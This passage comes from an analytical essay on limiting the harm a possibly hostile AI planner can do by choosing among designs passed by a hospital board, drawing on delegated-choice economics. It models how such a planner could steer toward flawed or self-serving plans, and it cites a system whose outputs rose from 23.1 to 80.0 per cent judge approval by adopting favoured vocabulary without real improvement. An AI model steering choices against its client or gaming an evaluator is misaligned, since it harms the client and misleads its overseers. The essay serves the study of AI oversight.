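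But earlier disputes about baselines suggest the objection that no baseline is neutral. If the company counts designs and the manager counts providers, they will get different values of b. On this view, the manager should stop looking for the right distribution and ask whose ends the planner serves and how much is at stake. A planner that chooses plans to expose patients' records is far more dangerous than one that chooses them to bring A revenue, even if both depart from a blind draw by 0.68 bits.

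The objection is right about ends and stakes. The table of harm probabilities assumed that the planner seeks harm, but the manager may think there is only a 1 per cent chance of that. If the planner does not seek harm, she can treat its choice as blind. On these assumptions, with b at 1 in 100 and N at 1,000, the overall probability of harm is about 2 per cent, and half of it comes from the chance that the planner seeks harm. With b at 3 in 10 and N at 2, the overall probability is 30.2 per cent, and it would still be 30 per cent if she knew that the planner did not seek harm.

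Yet the objection doesn't make the baseline irrelevant, because b needn't come from a neutral one. In the formula, b is the rate at which harmful plans turn up in the planner's own search. If the planner keeps its drafts, an auditor can estimate b by counting the harmful ones in a sample. Versions of B with renamed servers count as often as they appear in the drafts, so nobody has to decide how many designs they amount to. A quantilizer's baseline must be safe, but it needn't be neutral either. The manager and the company might agree that experienced consultants rarely design systems that leak, even while they disagree about how often a fair adviser would recommend A. Knowing the planner's goals is also not enough to judge the danger, because a planner that wants to expose patients' records can't do so through its choice of design if none of the designs that pass would expose them.

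Another worry is that a neutral choice can itself be unsafe. In a 2024 exchange under *How to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern Branwen argued that where unsafe options are common, even a neutral system is dangerous and slight steering adds a lot of risk. Simon Fischer replied that removing a hostile optimiser is still extremely useful because ordinary accidents and attackers are easier to defend against.

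The formula supports part of each position. Letting a hostile planner see two plans instead of one raises the probability of harm from b to 1 − (1 − b)², an increase of

b × (1 − b)

The extra chance of harm from a hostile choice between two plans, compared with a blind one, is about one in a million when the fraction of harmful plans, b, is one in a million. It is 21 percentage points when b is 0.3, and it peaks at 25 points when b is 0.5. So a choice between two plans, though it carries at most one bit, can matter a great deal if harmful plans are common. When b is 0.3, a public lottery would remove those 21 points but leave the 30 per cent chance of harm from a blind choice. Better review would do more than a lottery. If the board learned to spot the flaw and cut b from 0.3 to 0.01, a blind choice would do harm 1 per cent of the time and a hostile choice between two plans about 2 per cent.

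Fischer's reply holds if the board can find the common flaws. Ordinary testing can often find them, because a flaw that affects three designs in ten will soon show up in a sample. Testing misses rare flaws, and the most helpful remedy for those is to keep a hostile planner from searching for them. The two remedies therefore suit different values of b, and a board that doesn't know b has reason to use both.

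### How much the client could lose

If the hospital can put a value on each design, it can limit the damage without choosing any baseline. Suppose that it values the eight designs at between £1.8 million and £2.1 million. Whatever the planner picks is worth at least £1.8 million. Any other way of choosing among the eight, whether by lottery, by consultants or by a perfectly informed board, would give an average of at most £2.1 million. So

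client's loss from the planner's choice ≤ highest value in the passing set − lowest value in the passing set

and in this case steering can cost the hospital no more than £300,000. The limit stays the same if B publishes a hundred copies of each design under new names, and it holds whatever the planner's ends are.

The manager should work out this spread before she pays for experiments on the planner's motives. If it is £5,000, finding out why the planner favours A may cost more than the answer is worth. If the spread is large, the board's requirements leave out something the hospital cares about, and adding it would help whether or not the planner steers.

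Others may have a lot at stake even when the hospital's spread is small. The contract may be worth £2 million to A, and B's shareholders or the taxpayers who fund the hospital may care who gets it. Each of these parties has its own spread. The limit also covers only one decision at a time. Losses of £300,000 at each of 100 hospitals add up to £30 million, and no single hospital's figures include a danger that arises only when all of them use the same provider.

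Above all, the £300,000 limit depends on the board's valuations being right. If each valuation could be wrong by £100,000 in either direction, the true spread could be as large as £500,000. If a design that the board values at £2 million has a flaw that would cost £50 million, choosing it could do far more than £300,000 of harm.

### Setting a higher bar for approval

The board can shrink the spread by refusing the least valuable designs, but if it sets the minimum value too high, it may have to refuse every design the planner has found. Economists who study delegated choice have worked out how high to set that minimum. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider a client who can check the features of the project an agent proposes, but doesn't know which other projects the agent could have proposed. The client announces in advance which projects it will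 allow, and the agent picks its favourite among those.

Armstrong and Vickers started from a puzzle about company mergers, described in an earlier version of the paper (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008). Suppose that a regulator wants the largest total gain for firms and consumers together, and that a firm could propose either of two mergers. One would bring the firm 10 and cost consumers 4, a total gain of 6. The other would bring the firm 5 and consumers 3, a total gain of 8. A regulator who allows every merger with a positive total gain gets the first, because the firm prefers it. A regulator who allows only mergers that don't hurt consumers gets the second, which has the larger total gain, even though this rule considers only the effect on consumers. But if the first merger is the only one available, the stricter regulator blocks it and loses a gain of 6.

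Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the client should forbid some projects it would be glad to have. The client loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worth having, and the agent may then propose a much better one. The client should set a higher bar for projects that benefit the agent more, since an agent that gains a lot from a project will pass over many alternatives to propose it. Under fairly general conditions, the client should also allow a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

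The hospital's board could apply this by holding a design to a stricter standard the more A would earn from it. The board wouldn't need to know whether the planner cares about A's revenue, although the extra strictness would be wasted if the planner doesn't. The advice changes if the planner needs a reason to search. Armstrong and Vickers show that when finding projects takes the agent effort, the client may do better by allowing a few projects that are bad for the client, to reward the agent for looking. This matters for a firm of consultants, but perhaps less for an AI planner that searches as much as its operator tells it to.

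*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that a client who delegates a search can always expect at least half the value it would expect from seeing everything the agent found and taking the best, however badly the agent's interests conflict with its own. In the paper's model, the agent makes n independent draws from a distribution of possible solutions and proposes one, which the client accepts or rejects. If the client rejects it, both get zero. The client can guarantee itself this expected value by setting a minimum value for the proposals it accepts.

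The proof uses a rule that Ester Samuel-Cahn published in 1984 for a gambler who receives offers one at a time and has to accept or refuse each on the spot. The client sets its bar at the median of the best draw's value, meaning the level that the best of the n draws exceeds half the time. (This version leaves aside distributions in which exact ties with the bar are likely.)

1. Half the time, at least one draw clears the bar. The agent then proposes one that does, since otherwise it gets nothing, and the client receives at least the bar. On average this is worth half the bar.
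2. A draw that clears the bar also brings the client some excess above it. If no other draw clears the bar, the agent has to propose that one. The other draws all fail at least half the time, so the client collects, on average, at least half of the total excess of all the draws.
3. The total excess is at least as large as the excess of the best draw. The client's average is therefore at least half of the bar plus half of the best draw's average excess, which is at least half of the best draw's average value.

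The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, if the two parties' values are unrelated and vary continuously. If the client can also see how much the agent gains and there are many draws, it can reach about 74.5 per cent by accepting a proposal that is very good for the agent only if it is very good for the client too. In *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) extend the approach to a large class of search problems and again find that the client keeps a fixed fraction of the ideal.

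These fractions describe the worst case, and the client can often do better. Suppose the planner draws eight designs, each equally likely to be worth anything from zero to £1 million to the hospital. The best of the eight is worth £889,000 on average.

| Lowest value the board accepts | Average result if the planner's interests are unrelated to the hospital's | Average result if they are directly opposed |
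|---|---|---|
| Zero | £500,000 | £111,000 |
| £680,000 | £802,000 | £742,000 |
| £917,000 (the median rule) | £479,000 | £477,000 |

With a bar of £680,000, even a hostile planner can cause a loss of at most about 17 per cent. The median rule does much worse here because it rejects everything half the time, but its guarantee holds for every distribution.

The board also has to keep to its bar. If the planner proposes a design worth £600,000 and the old system is worth nothing, the board will be tempted to accept. A planner that expects the board to give in will ignore the bar. The voter in Romer and Rosenthal's budget referendum had the same problem. If she could have committed in advance to refusing anything over 110, the proposer would have asked for 110 instead of 140.

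Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, in their model, the board would do no better by asking the planner for a menu or a full report on its search. A client can get the same outcome as any such arrangement by accepting or rejecting a single proposal under a suitable rule. Their proof concerns one agent, so it doesn't show that the competing planners in Drexler's scheme would be useless.

None of this needs a neutral baseline, but to set the bar the client needs some idea of how many plans the planner looked at and how their values vary. More importantly, these results assume that the client can measure the value of the plan it receives. The hospital can compare prices and response times, but not the eventual cost of leaving A. Wahi describes a system in use whose automated judge passed 23.1 per cent of its explanations. After a change to the system's instructions, the judge passed 80.0 per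 cent, because the explanations had taken up vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before, but a bar set on the judge's score would have let those explanations through.

When the board can't see a harm, searching more designs can do more harm than good. Suppose that the measured value of a design is again anything up to £1 million, and that 1 design in 100 has a flaw the board can't see. If the planner looks at 1,000 designs instead of ten, the best measured value rises from £909,000 to £999,000 on average, but the probability that a hostile planner finds a flawed design rises from about 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. If the flaw would cost the hospital £50 million, the hospital should be willing to give up the extra £90,000 and limit the planner to ten designs.
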